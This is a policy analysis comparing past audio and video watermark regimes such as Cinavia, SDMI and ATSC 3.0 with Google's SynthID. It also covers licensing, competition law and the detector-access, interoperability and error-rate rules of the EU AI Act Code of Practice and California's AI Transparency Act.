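Cinavia is an inaudible watermark in film soundtracks, owned by Verance, a company in San Diego. Studios license it to mark their films, and Blu-ray players contain the detector. If a player finds the mark on a disc where it shouldn't be, such as a home-made copy of a film, it cuts the sound.

Makers of Blu-ray players have to support Cinavia, Verance's watermark. Blu-ray discs use an encryption system called AACS, and a company needs keys from the system's licensing body, AACS LA, to make a player for them. AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) requires licensed players to run Verance's detector and act on the result. The rule has applied since February 2012, according to Philips' *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?* (2017). Studios can choose whether to mark their films.

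Eight companies license the AACS technology. They are the film companies Disney and Warner Bros., the electronics makers Sony, Panasonic and Toshiba, and the computer companies IBM, Intel and Microsoft. Verance owns the watermark but is not one of the eight, so it does not decide who has to read it.

The licence requires players to respond to two marks. The "No Home Use" mark is for copies not meant for home viewing, such as cinema prints, and a player that detects it must stop the film. The "Trusted Source" mark is for ordinary releases, which should appear on a disc only in one of 13 approved protected formats. If a player detects it outside those formats, it must mute the sound for at least 15 seconds, disable the un-mute button and show a message about Cinavia. The owner of another format can apply to have it added to the list, and it is added automatically unless AACS LA objects within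 30 days.

AACS LA also publishes part of the detection threshold. For a film of an hour or more, one rule splits the soundtrack into stretches of 200 seconds and mutes the player only if the detector finds the mark in at least seven of nine stretches in a row. If the detector finds a mark in any one stretch with probability $q$, and the stretches are independent, the chance that nine stretches trigger the mute is

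$$\sum_{k=7}^{9}\binom{9}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{9-k}$$

Suppose, using made-up rates, that the detector wrongly finds a mark in 1 percent of unmarked stretches and correctly finds it in 90 percent of marked ones. The chance that nine unmarked stretches would trigger the mute is less than one in a trillion, and the detector would mute a pirated copy within half an hour about 95 percent of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, because a soundtrack that causes one error may cause another.

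Verance writes the detector's specifications, so it decides what counts as finding the mark in a single stretch of audio and shares control of the threshold with AACS LA. Google, by contrast, controls SynthID's threshold alone and does not publish it.

The published rule also helps explain why Cinavia's *How can I use professional content in my own home movies* advises people to keep each film clip to 10 minutes and leave at least 10 minutes between clips. The quickest rule for the Trusted Source mark needs 13 marked stretches of 50 seconds, or nearly 11 minutes, so a 10-minute clip is too short to trigger it.

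When the sound cuts out, customers complain to the player's maker, which has no right to change the detection result. The on-screen message may refer them only to the maker or to Verance, unless another party gives written permission to be named. It may not suggest that AACS LA, Verance or the studios are responsible.

The maker needs a second licence because the AACS companies' patent licence excludes watermarking. Verance began licensing its detector for high-definition players in 2007 and promised reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, according to Widescreen Review's *Verance Announces Availability Of Audio Watermark Technology For High-Definition Entertainment Formats* (2007). If the mark is not available on such terms, AACS LA may suspend or remove the duty to look for it, so a maker that thinks Verance is overcharging has to persuade AACS LA to act.

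In 2020 Verance sued Samsung in New York over unpaid fees. TorrentFreak's *Samsung Faces $1.3m Lawsuit Over Cinavia Anti-Piracy Tech Licensing Fees* (2020) gives Verance's account. Samsung licensed Cinavia in 2011 and put it in more than 40 million players. Verance waived some fees until 2017, when it said Samsung no longer met the technical conditions for the waiver. Samsung never signed the new agreements Verance then offered, and by September 2019 it had shipped another seven million products without paying. Verance claimed $1,010,738, or about 14 cents a product, plus $299,267 in late fees. It is unclear how the case ended.

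Fourteen cents is a small part of a player's price, but it is more than the 8 or 10 cents per device that AACS LA lists for its own keys. Samsung could reject Verance's new terms, but its AACS licence left it in a weak position because it couldn't drop the detector and go on making licensed Blu-ray players. No comparable industry licence ties OpenAI or Apple to SynthID.

Cinavia also shows what can happen when attackers own a detector. Anyone with a Blu-ray player can test as many altered copies as they like, whereas Google sets daily limits on the use of its detector. Yet ten years after Cinavia's launch, TorrentFreak described it as a nuisance to pirates. One reason may be that testing is slow, since a player needs roughly 11 to 23 minutes of marked sound before it reacts to the Trusted Source mark. Pirates could also get around the watermark more easily, without defeating it, by using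 software video players, which tend not to check for it.

### Why the DVD industry never chose a watermark

The DVD industry tried to add a similar watermark a decade before the Blu-ray rule took effect. The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licenses the encryption on DVDs, wanted players and drives to detect a mark that would control whether they could play or copy a film.

Two groups of companies offered competing watermarks. Philips, Macrovision and Digimarc formed the Millennium Group (Digital Broadcasting, 2000), and IBM, NEC, Hitachi, Pioneer and Sony formed the Galaxy Group (Protein, *Galaxy Group Goes On The Attack*). Several of these companies made DVD players or drives, so the winning group could expect to collect fees from its competitors.

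Technical quality does not seem to have been the main obstacle. DVD CCA tested whether the marks were invisible, survived copying and resisted hacking, and whether the detectors were cheap and avoided false positives. Widescreen Review reported that both marks had met the criteria by the time DVD CCA suspended the process in January 2000.

The two groups later combined their bids. Every company except IBM joined the merged offer, and Macrovision became its licensing agent, according to CDRinfo's *Interim DVD CCA passes selection of video watermarking standard*. Player makers would have needed only one licence, and DVD CCA no longer had to choose between the two groups.

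DVD CCA restarted the process but still did not reach a decision. It aimed to finish in September 2001, then by 30 April 2002. The film studios' trade body, the MPAA (2002), told the US Senate that DVD CCA had moved the deadline again, to 1 August, so that its board and a council of 27 companies could study the question further. DVD CCA then announced that its interim board's term had ended on 31 July without a choice. In October 2005 it was seeking new proposals for marking content, according to its *News Archive*.

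Outsiders had little chance of finding out why, since DVD CCA had put a gag order on its board, according to CDRinfo's *Industry blamed for missing content-protection deadline*. One plausible reason is that the studios would have gained most from the watermark, while electronics and computer makers would have paid for detectors that made their products less useful to customers.

The drawn-out process protected manufacturers from a watermark they might not have wanted, but it left the industry without one. Google signed up partners one at a time, so it never had to get its competitors to agree on a common mark. That helped SynthID spread, but it also meant that nobody negotiated rules for all the adopters together.

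### SDMI and the threat to researchers

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record, electronics and technology companies, adopted Verance's watermark for the first phase of its copy-protection scheme. In September 2000 it invited the public to attack candidate technologies for the second phase for a cash prize.

Entrants received one song with and without a watermark, and a second song with the watermark, which they had to remove. They could submit altered files to an online service that judged whether they had succeeded. Google's researchers now consider it risky to give outsiders matching marked and unmarked copies.

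A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, reported that it had defeated all four watermarks in the contest. The team gave up the prize because claiming it would have required keeping the methods confidential. In April 2001, shortly before the team was due to present its results, an official of SDMI and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) wrote to Felten, warning that publication could expose the researchers to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts the breaking of copy protection.

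The team withdrew its paper. In June it asked a court to rule that it could publish. The RIAA said it had never intended to sue, the team presented the paper in August, and a federal judge dismissed the case in November.

SDMI had meanwhile confirmed its choice of Verance on 21 May, after a year of comparing watermarks from 14 vendors. Stereophile's *Verance Reconfirmed as SDMI Standard* reported that SDMI also abandoned the second phase, which many people blamed for delaying the DVD-Audio format.

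The letter delayed the paper by about four months, although the music industry never sued. Google bans bulk checks by software on its portal, so a researcher who measured the portal's error rates at scale could face a similar threat for breaking the terms of use. An exception for registered researchers would remove much of that risk.

### Nielsen, Arbitron and an order to help a competitor

Arbitron measured radio audiences in the United States. Stations added inaudible codes to their broadcasts, and volunteers carried a device called the Portable People Meter, which used the codes to record what they heard. The ratings helped set the price of radio advertising, so stations had a strong commercial reason to carry the codes even if nobody forced them to.

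In December 2012 the television ratings company Nielsen agreed to buy Arbitron for about $1.6 billion, according to IPWatchdog's *Nielsen to Divest and License Assets and IP to Acquire Arbitron* (2013), or $1.3 billion, according to MediaPost's *Nielsen Consents, Agrees To Divest PPM's Cross-Platform Measurement Tech*. Arbitron was working with comScore, which measured internet audiences, on a system for the sports broadcaster ESPN that would follow audiences across media.

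The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) worried more about the new business of national cross-platform measurement than about radio ratings. It alleged that Nielsen and Arbitron would have competed in that business if they had not merged, and that advertisers, agencies and programme makers would probably pay more without that competition, as it explained when it approved the final order.

The FTC let Nielsen buy Arbitron on condition that it sell or license technology, intellectual property and data to a buyer the FTC approved, with the licence lasting at least eight years (*Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, 2013). In 2014 the FTC approved comScore, which would receive Arbitron's LinkMeter technology, licences to other assets, equipment and services. Nielsen also had to provide technical help and could not stop comScore from hiring key Arbitron employees,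 according to Next TV's *FTC OK's Nielsen's Spin-Off of LinkMeter Tech To comScore*.

These conditions were there because a competitor needed data, working equipment and people who understood the system, as well as permission to use an invention. But the order covered only cross-platform measurement. Nielsen kept the radio ratings business and did not have to open the meters to the public.

The commissioners approved the settlement by two votes to one, with another commissioner recused. Joshua Wright, who dissented, doubted that the FTC could predict harm in a market that did not yet exist. Any regulator that wanted to act early on AI watermark detection would have to answer the same objection.

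### The watermark in ATSC 3.0 television

ATSC 3.0 is a broadcast television standard, sold in the United States as NextGen TV. Broadcasters can use it to offer interactive features, but many viewers watch through a cable or satellite box that may pass on only the picture and sound. A watermark in the soundtrack can still reach the television and identify which features to load.

The standard's developer, the Advanced Television Systems Committee (ATSC), needed separate watermarks for sound and pictures. A specialist group recommended Verance's technology for sound and Sony's for pictures, subject to approval by a higher technical group and the members, according to TV Technology's *ATSC Group Recommends Verance and Sony Technology for ATSC 3.0*. The sound watermark became a standard in September 2016 with ATSC's *Audio Watermark Emission* (2016).

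Broadcasters do not have to use the watermark, according to ATSC's summary of the standard. Television makers also seem to have had a choice, because TV Technology's *Hisense To Launch ATSC 3.0 Watermark Support For NextGen TVs* described Hisense as the first to launch detection commercially. Verance has therefore had to win customers individually. Verance (2023) announced agreements with the broadcasters Sinclair, Gray, Graham and Capitol, and told them that the watermark could bring their interactive services to up to five times as many homes.

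ATSC asks patent holders to declare their terms but does not set them. The notice it puts in affected standards, quoted in Sony's declaration (2022), takes no position on whether the patents are valid and refers companies to the patent holder for details. Verance's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that every holder of patents on the watermarks has promised reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

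A television maker may still have to negotiate separately for the watermark patents, because Via LA's single licence covers many companies' ATSC 3.0 patents but excludes both watermark standards. For comparison, Avanci, which runs another ATSC 3.0 patent pool, charges $2.75 or $3.00 per television or set-top box, depending on when the maker signs.

Verance also states that its Aspect product is the only commercial implementation of the ATSC watermarks. However, the specifications are public and other companies can license the patents, so a competitor could build its own version that reads the same marks. This makes Verance's position weaker than Google's.

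### What fair licensing terms cover

Once an industry has built a patented invention into its products, the patent holder can demand far more money than it could have at the start. Standards bodies try to prevent this by asking patent holders to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms (FRAND, or RAND in many American documents). The patent holder may charge a fee, but similar companies should get similar terms. The promise does not set a price, so the parties can still disagree about what is reasonable.

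FRAND promises usually cover patents that a company cannot avoid if it follows the standard. AACS LA defines an unavoidable patent claim as one that covers something in the specification that cannot be implemented without infringing that claim or another claim of the same patent.

A company needs keys as well as patent licences to play an encrypted disc. AACS LA supplies the keys in batches, charges $500 to fulfil each order, and can invalidate them later. Its licensees must store the most sensitive keys in a locked safe or somewhere equally secure.

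The same gap would be very large for SynthID. If Google promised FRAND licences for all its SynthID patents, a competitor could train its own image encoder and detector without risking a lawsuit over those patents. But it would still need a copy of Google's detector, or access to a service that ran it, to read Google's marks.

Patent terms also would not determine which threshold Google uses, how long it supports old marks or how it settles disputes about results, so a company with a fair patent licence could still receive an unfair detection result.

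A watermark's owner can promise more than patent licences. Verance's 2007 offer also included specifications and working implementations, and the FTC required Nielsen to provide data, equipment and technical help. For SynthID, a useful promise would also cover detection results. Google could commit to requiring the same strength of evidence whether it names itself or a partner as a file's source, to keep detecting the watermark in a former partner's old files, and to let an independent examiner check both. It could do this without publishing the detector.

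### Where Google's position differs

| Watermark | Owner | Why others used it | Does the owner compete with the users? | Outside limit on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinavia | Verance | Players had to detect it under the AACS licence | No | AACS LA can suspend the duty |
| DVD proposals | Two groups of companies, later mostly merged | The industry never adopted one | Yes, several made players or drives | DVD CCA did not have to choose either |
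| SDMI's first mark | Verance | SDMI chose it | No | SDMI's members could choose another |
| Arbitron's codes | Arbitron, then Nielsen | Stations wanted ratings | Not with stations, but with comScore in measurement | The FTC's conditions on the purchase |
| ATSC sound mark | Verance | By choice | No | Promised patent terms and a public specification |
| ATSC picture mark | Sony | By choice | Yes, Sony sells televisions | Promised patent terms and a public specification |
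| SynthID | Google | By agreement with Google | Yes, in AI models and services | Partners can refuse or leave |

Verance benefited from the strongest obligation, but it made neither players nor films, so it did not compete with the companies that had to use its mark. Google has no licence that forces other AI companies to use SynthID, but it competes with several companies that use it. If Google could also make the mark compulsory, for example by requiring it in apps on its Android store, it would have Verance's advantage and a much larger conflict of interest. This is hypothetical, but the Blu-ray case shows that a company can become dependent on a watermark because it needs something else from the same licence.

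Blu-ray makers also put the detector in products that customers owned. Verance could not change the result on those players by updating a website, although a manufacturer might update their software. Google can change the portal's answers for everyone at once, and partners and users cannot keep using an older version if they object.

### What competition law might add

There appears to be no published competition-law analysis of AI watermarks. The closest work concerns the power of large platforms over other AI services. The DMA High-Level Group (2026), which advises the European Commission on regulating powerful online platforms under the Digital Markets Act, warned that building AI into these platforms gives their owners opportunities to favour their own products, and that users may become locked in if rival services cannot work with the platform.

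Similar concerns could apply to detection. Google offers SynthID checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, so millions of people can encounter its detector without looking for it. Even a technically better watermark would be at a disadvantage if Google refused to check for it in those products, because its maker would have to persuade people to visit another website whenever they saw a suspicious picture.

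Regulators could require Google to give other checking services access, but the terms would affect how much control Google kept. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) analyses a July 2026 European Commission decision on opening Google's Android system to competing AI assistants. The final decision covered 12 of the 13 features in an earlier draft, but for five of them, rivals would have to pass a certification process run by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Keeping the Gate* argues that this gives Alphabet back some of the discretion the draft would have removed.

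The risk that watermarks will be removed or forged makes the case for vetting even stronger with a detector, but Google would keep much of its control if it did the vetting itself. An independent body could certify checking services against published security rules, and Google would then have to serve any company that passed.

The FTC could impose conditions on Nielsen because Nielsen was buying a competitor. Google has spread SynthID through partnerships, which do not necessarily lead to a merger review. To challenge Google's conduct, a competition authority would probably have to define the relevant market, show that Google had power in it and explain how it was abusing that power. This could be difficult while the public portal is free and companies can choose Meta's watermark, Content Credentials or their own system. Google could also argue, correctly, that a common detector helps the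 public.

The easiest case to prove might come from a business that wanted to read SynthID marks in its own product, offered to meet reasonable security conditions and still could not get access, because it could show which customers it had lost. A photographer whose genuine picture the portal wrongly flagged might suffer more, but would have a weaker competition complaint because the harm would come from a mistake, not from a loss of competition.

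## What the law requires of a detector's owner

Competition law might one day limit Google's control of its detector. The European Union's AI Act already sets some limits in outline. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide AI systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article does not specify who may use a detector, how much a check may cost or how often a detector may be wrong.

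Those details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics, civil society groups and member states, and OpenAI says it contributed. Signing is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies with Article 50. Delbianco and colleagues explain that non-signatories have to document for themselves how they meet the law, may have to compare their own measures with the Code's, and may face more questions from the authorities.

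Article 50(2) took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable, meaning people can check for several companies' marks without knowing which detector to use.

The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories to the Code at the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Only 103 of them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, signed the section for AI providers, which contains the rules on detection. Apple, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs did not sign that section, so Google and OpenAI are the only companies in the SynthID partnerships that have accepted the detection rules. The others still have to obey Article 50(2) in the EU, but they can propose their own way of doing it.

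### Who gets to use the detector

A signatory must give people a way to check for every kind of mark it uses. The Code allows three forms: a public specification from which anyone can build a detector, software that people run themselves, or a cloud service that people in the EU can reach through a programming interface. The final text does not require companies to host the tools in the EU or let people run them locally, although the law firm Freshfields' summary, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), describes such a duty. A company can keep its detector on American servers as long as people in the EU can use it and the company follows EU rules on sending personal data abroad.

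A signatory may also rely on another company's detector, but it remains responsible for complying with the Code. For example, if OpenAI's checking site runs on Google's detector and that detector doesn't meet the Code's requirements, OpenAI is still responsible.

Checks must be free, except that a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a fee if its detector is expensive to run and one user sends an unusually large number of requests. The fee must be in proportion to the running costs. Every signatory, large or small, must give free, unlimited checks to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions, civil society organisations and "trusted flaggers", which are organisations with official EU status for reporting illegal content.

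Google's portal does not meet this rule by itself because it bars bulk queries, as Rijo reported when it opened. Google needs a separate way for the groups on the list to run them. The portal's limits on ordinary visitors look easier to defend, since the Code encourages companies to use rate limits against attackers.

A company must let the general public use its detector if the public may see its AI content. It can restrict access to the detector when only a closed group will see the content, for example inside a professional tool with safeguards against wider circulation.

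OpenAI's figures show why the Code also lets companies restrict unreliable text detectors to verified experts. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector, with a target false positive rate of 1 percent, found the company's textGrain watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token psychology passages and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. Detection fell to 17 percent when a quarter of the words changed.

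OpenAI invites researchers and expert organisations to apply and decides case by case. Anthropic names nearly the same groups as the Code and uses a request form. Both companies vet applicants themselves. The Code does not define an "independent researcher", give rejected applicants a way to object, or specify who decides when text detection has become reliable enough for the restriction to end.

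### What a check must return and what the owner may keep

Anyone who checks a file can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result. The copy must contain at least a hash of the file, an identifier for the detector and the time. This would help the photographer in the earlier dispute, because the company could not later deny having given that verdict on that file. The photographer would have to keep the exact file, or the hash would not match. The copy need not include the detector's version, the score or the threshold, so an examiner would still need the company's records to repeat the check.

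The result must also state, where technically feasible, whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or some other technique. If the watermark contains further information, the signatory must include that too. Taken literally, this would require Google to show everything in the SynthID payload. That seems reasonable for a company name or model number, but if the payload ever held an account number, data protection law would be a strong argument against showing it to strangers.

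Signatories to the Code may use submitted files only to look for marks, with exceptions for purposes such as security and keeping the detector working. Google would not be allowed to use the portal to study which of ChatGPT's pictures the public finds suspicious, although outsiders would struggle to notice if it did. Signatories must delete each file immediately after the check, but they may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. The media signature that Google keeps for 24 hours probably fits this exception if Google uses it only to prevent abuse, although it reveals more than a traffic log.

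Checks that run on the user's own device avoid the problem. Anthropic's tool *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads Content Credentials in the browser, so the file never leaves the user's computer. The tool cannot check text, because Anthropic keeps the watermark key.

The Code also requires a company that replaces its detector to make sure the new one works at least as well and can still read older marks. A company that retires its detector without replacing it, perhaps because it is closing down, must hand it to the authorities so that they can still identify old content.

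These rules would only partly protect OpenAI if it left SynthID. OpenAI would still have to keep its old pictures detectable, but the duty to hand over a detector applies only to companies that developed their own. Google would have to keep its detector working for its own files, but the Code does not clearly require it to do so for a former partner's. The argument that it must would be stronger if Google had signed as a supplier of watermarking technology as well as an AI provider, because the Code's commitments would then apply to the technology it supplies. The Commission's list of signatories does not show the role in which each company signed. OpenAI would be safer with a contract clause requiring Google to keep detecting its old pictures.

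### Four ways to connect the detectors

A European Commission (2026) study of text marking defined interoperability as the feasibility of using one detection approach for any provider and any technology. No such detector exists for watermarks, so the Code instead calls for connecting separate detectors. Signatories must adopt at least one of four solutions by 2 February 2027.

Suppose a fact-checker at a regional newspaper receives a picture of a collapsed bridge. It has no metadata and came from a start-up's image generator with 20,000 users. Checkers now have to try each company's system in turn (IPTC, 2026). The fact-checker would probably try Google, OpenAI and Meta and never think of the start-up.

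With a standard interface, every detector accepts queries in the same format. The fact-checker uploads the picture to a general checking site, which forwards it to the detectors and collects their answers. The start-up's detector finds the mark. But the site didn't know which company to ask, so it may have sent the picture to all of them. Every company it queried probably has a copy, at least briefly, and now knows that somebody doubts the picture.

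Querying every detector also produces more false alarms, just as looking for many old versions of a watermark does. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag one unmarked file in a thousand and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag about 2 percent of unmarked files. If each wrongly flags one in a hundred, that rises to about 18 percent. A checking site could compensate by demanding stronger evidence when it queries more detectors, but it would need their confidence scores. An earlier draft of the Code, which PYMNTS quotes, would have had detectors report them, but the final text does not require this. Scores would also help attackers, so a safer design might share scores only with vetted checking sites.

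The start-up would need a hosted detector that returns results in the standard format, a place on the checking sites' list, and enough computing power. If sites forwarded a million files a day to every detector, which is about as many as Google handles, the start-up would have to check all of them. It could charge a commercial checking site for this, but not a fact-checker. To reduce the load, the Code forbids companies that use this option to send unnecessary queries when the content already shows which detector to use.

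A signpost is an open mark in the content that shows which detector to use. The fact-checker's software reads it and sends the picture only to the start-up, which computes the result, so no other company learns of the query. The start-up could still refuse the request, though that would break the Code's rules on access.

The signpost can't replace the detector, because an attacker can probably copy or erase a mark that everyone knows how to read. Copying the start-up's signpost onto a genuine photo would do limited harm, since the start-up's detector would not find its watermark there. Erasing the signpost would do more harm, because the fact-checker would have to go back to trying every company. The start-up would also have to add the signpost without weakening its watermark, and register it somewhere. Whoever kept the register could leave a company out, which is a smaller version of the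 power C2PA has over its trust list. SynthID could not serve as a signpost as Google runs it now, because the public can read it only by asking Google or one of its partners.

According to Freshfields, the Code's second draft, from March 2026, made a publicly readable watermark a separate duty for audio, images and video. If that mark had stated that AI made the file, anyone could have learned that without a detector owner's help. In the final text, a publicly readable mark is one of four ways to meet the interoperability duty, and it only has to show people where to ask.

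When the European Commission (2025) published the first draft, it asked for technical views on creating "shared aggregated verifier(s)". The final version allows a group of signatories to run a shared detector together. The fact-checker uploads the picture once, and the consortium's service looks for every member's mark. The operator learns of the query, computes the verdict and can refuse to answer. The start-up's rivals see the picture only if one of them is the operator or the operator shares it with them.

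A consortium must be open to any other signatory, including small companies, and its detector must not depend on which members take part. The start-up would have to sign the Code and either adopt a common watermark or give the operator a detector for its own watermark. For text, giving the operator the key would also let it forge the start-up's watermark. The Code allows safeguards for confidential technical information but doesn't specify who should hold the keys.

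Google's portal resembles a shared detector because one upload covers several companies, but Google alone runs it and the others join by private agreement. For the arrangement to qualify as a consortium, Google would have to run the service jointly with other signatories and admit any signatory that wanted to take part. OpenAI could also invoke the rule that the detector must treat members alike if Google named OpenAI on weaker evidence than it required to name itself.

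The last option is any other solution that achieves comparable interoperability between signatories. It could support open detectors or the present arrangement. If companies published their detectors, the fact-checker could run all of them on their own computer without anyone seeing or refusing the query, but forging watermarks would become easier. Publishing half of each text key would reduce that danger, though the owner would still make the final decision. Google could also argue that its portal is already comparable. That argument looks weak while Meta, which has signed the Code, uses its own watermark that the portal can't read.

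| Solution | Who learns of the query | Who computes the verdict | Who can refuse | What the start-up needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard interface | The checking site and every company it queries | Each company, for its own mark | The site, and each company for its own detector | A hosted detector in the standard format, and a listing |
| Signpost | The start-up | The start-up | The start-up | A second mark, an entry in a register and its own detector |
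| Shared detector | The consortium's operator | The operator | The operator | To sign the Code and supply a detector or adopt a common mark |
| Comparable solution, if companies publish their detectors | Nobody | The fact-checker's computer | Nobody | A detector it is willing to publish |

The signpost gives the start-up and the fact-checker the most privacy among the solutions that keep detectors closed. But it is easy to erase, so a good system would probably use signposts first and a standard interface when there is no signpost. The Code allows that combination but does not require it.

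### What the companies have announced

With less than two months to go, the large signatories have said little about which of the four solutions they will choose. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) wrote that Google was working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI to spread "interoperable watermarking tools using SynthID", but did not name any of the four solutions. The phrase suggests that Google considers a watermark interoperable if many companies use it. That approach would leave Google with the central role it has now.

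In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) pointed to Meta's work in C2PA and Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups. A fact-checker can't learn from either body's work which detector can read a picture whose metadata is gone, unless the companies add something like a signpost. Anthropic has promised more technical guidance, but it doesn't name a solution on its page on marking either.

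OpenAI plans to release the textGrain technology as open source, but as with SynthID-Text, outsiders would still need the key to detect ChatGPT's text. If each company had its own detector, connecting them would still require one of the four solutions.

Google and Meta both complained that too many labels and disclosures could confuse people. That is a fair worry about visible labels, but it isn't a reason to keep detectors separate, because connecting them would give people fewer places to check.

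Even if every company complied, the fact-checker could still be left with several tools. Google might set up a consortium, for example, while Meta chose signposts and Anthropic a standard interface. The Code requires a shared detector to work with other detection solutions, and signatories have promised to cooperate on common standards. The European Commission planned to launch two task forces in September 2026, and the one for AI providers would be the obvious place to agree on a single format. The Commission has also committed the AI Office, its unit for overseeing AI, to reviewing the Code at least every two years, which leaves room to narrow the choices later.

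### California, China and India

California also requires AI companies to offer detectors, though its rules are simpler. The state passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and an October 2025 amendment moved the starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50(2) took effect. The act covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users and are available to the public in California.

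Such a company must offer a free public tool that shows whether its system made or altered an image, video or audio clip. The act does not cover text. The tool must accept a file or a web address and work through a programming interface, so people can use it without visiting the company's website. It must show any information it finds about the system that made the file, but nothing that identifies a person. The company may place reasonable limits on access to address demonstrable security risks. Google would therefore need a security reason for any limit it put on Californian users, and attacks on image watermarks would be a strong one.

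Under the California law, a company that licenses its system must also require licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to mark content. It must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability. This gives an AI model's supplier a legal reason to control how others mark its output.

From 1 January 2027, the 2025 amendment also requires large online platforms to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, and to let users see what they find. Content Credentials fit that description well. SynthID is one company's technology, so a social network can probably comply without running Google's detector. The law gives platforms a reason to support C2PA but leaves them free to ignore watermarks they can't read.

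China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require platforms to check the metadata of uploaded files for AI labels. India's February 2026 amendment to its internet rules requires large social media platforms to ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and to verify the answer with technical tools.

### What the rules leave to the owner

Neither the EU's Code nor California's act sets a maximum error rate for detectors. The Code calls for "low error rates" on varied samples but gives no number. A company that accepts one false alarm in 100 and a company that accepts one in 100,000 could both claim to comply. Until the AI Office endorses common benchmarks, each company tests its detector against its own. The authorities can ask for the documentation, but the AI Act protects trade secrets in it, so the public may never see the error rates.

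The rule on unlimited access may reveal more about a detector's error rates than the rules on testing. With unlimited access, a researcher could run 3,000 checks in a day, which would take one Gemini account 300 days. They could also generate watermarked pictures, edit them and count how many the detector missed, or test whether the portal named OpenAI more readily than Google. These tests would measure the effects of the threshold and the calibration files without revealing either. This would work only if companies approved researchers whose findings might embarrass them.

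Independent audits are optional. A signatory may invite outside experts to test its system, and it must give the authorities access to its detector when they make a reasoned request. An authority could use that access to run a serious audit, but no rule requires it to do so regularly or to publish the results.

The Code also has no appeal procedure for a wrong verdict. Signatories must follow up on well-founded reports that they have fallen short of its rules. A photographer whose genuine picture the portal flagged could try reporting it, but one false alarm doesn't put a company in breach, since every detector makes some. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it, but the authority would check whether the company had broken the rules, not whether the photograph was real. California requires companies to collect feedback on how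 well their detection tools work. This might improve the tools over time, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a ruling on a particular file.

Delbianco and colleagues propose that a company also issue a certificate before launch, listing the types of content, lengths, languages and edits for which its detector's error rates hold. Users could then see whether their file was of a kind the company had tested, and the detector could answer "inconclusive" when the evidence was too weak for a verdict. The Code permits that answer, but it also lets a company report only yes or no.

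Nemecek and colleagues make a broader proposal. They looked at the claims about text watermarks that outsiders can't verify and linked them to five requirements:

| Requirement | What it would help to settle | Position under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Release of matched outputs, with and without the watermark | Whether the mark harms a particular model's writing | No duty |
| Disclosure of the configuration | How strong the mark is, and when the software switches it off | Authorities can request documents; the public can't |
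| Accredited audits | Whether a company's keys identify its users | Outside experts are optional |
| A shared evaluation protocol | Whether companies' accuracy figures are comparable | Internal benchmarks until common ones exist |
| Interoperable detection | Whether one check can cover several companies | Due by 2 February 2027 |

Interoperable detection is the only requirement with a deadline. It also takes the least control from detector owners, because each company can keep its own threshold and keys under any of the Code's four solutions.

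Accredited audits would probably add the most. An auditor could inspect the configuration, the calibration and the assignment of keys without making them public, which avoids the usual objection that openness helps attackers. The auditor could also handle matched outputs, which for image watermarks would be much safer than releasing them publicly. But somebody has to accredit the auditors and pay them. If the detector's owner did both, the audit would have the same conflict of interest as the detector's verdicts.
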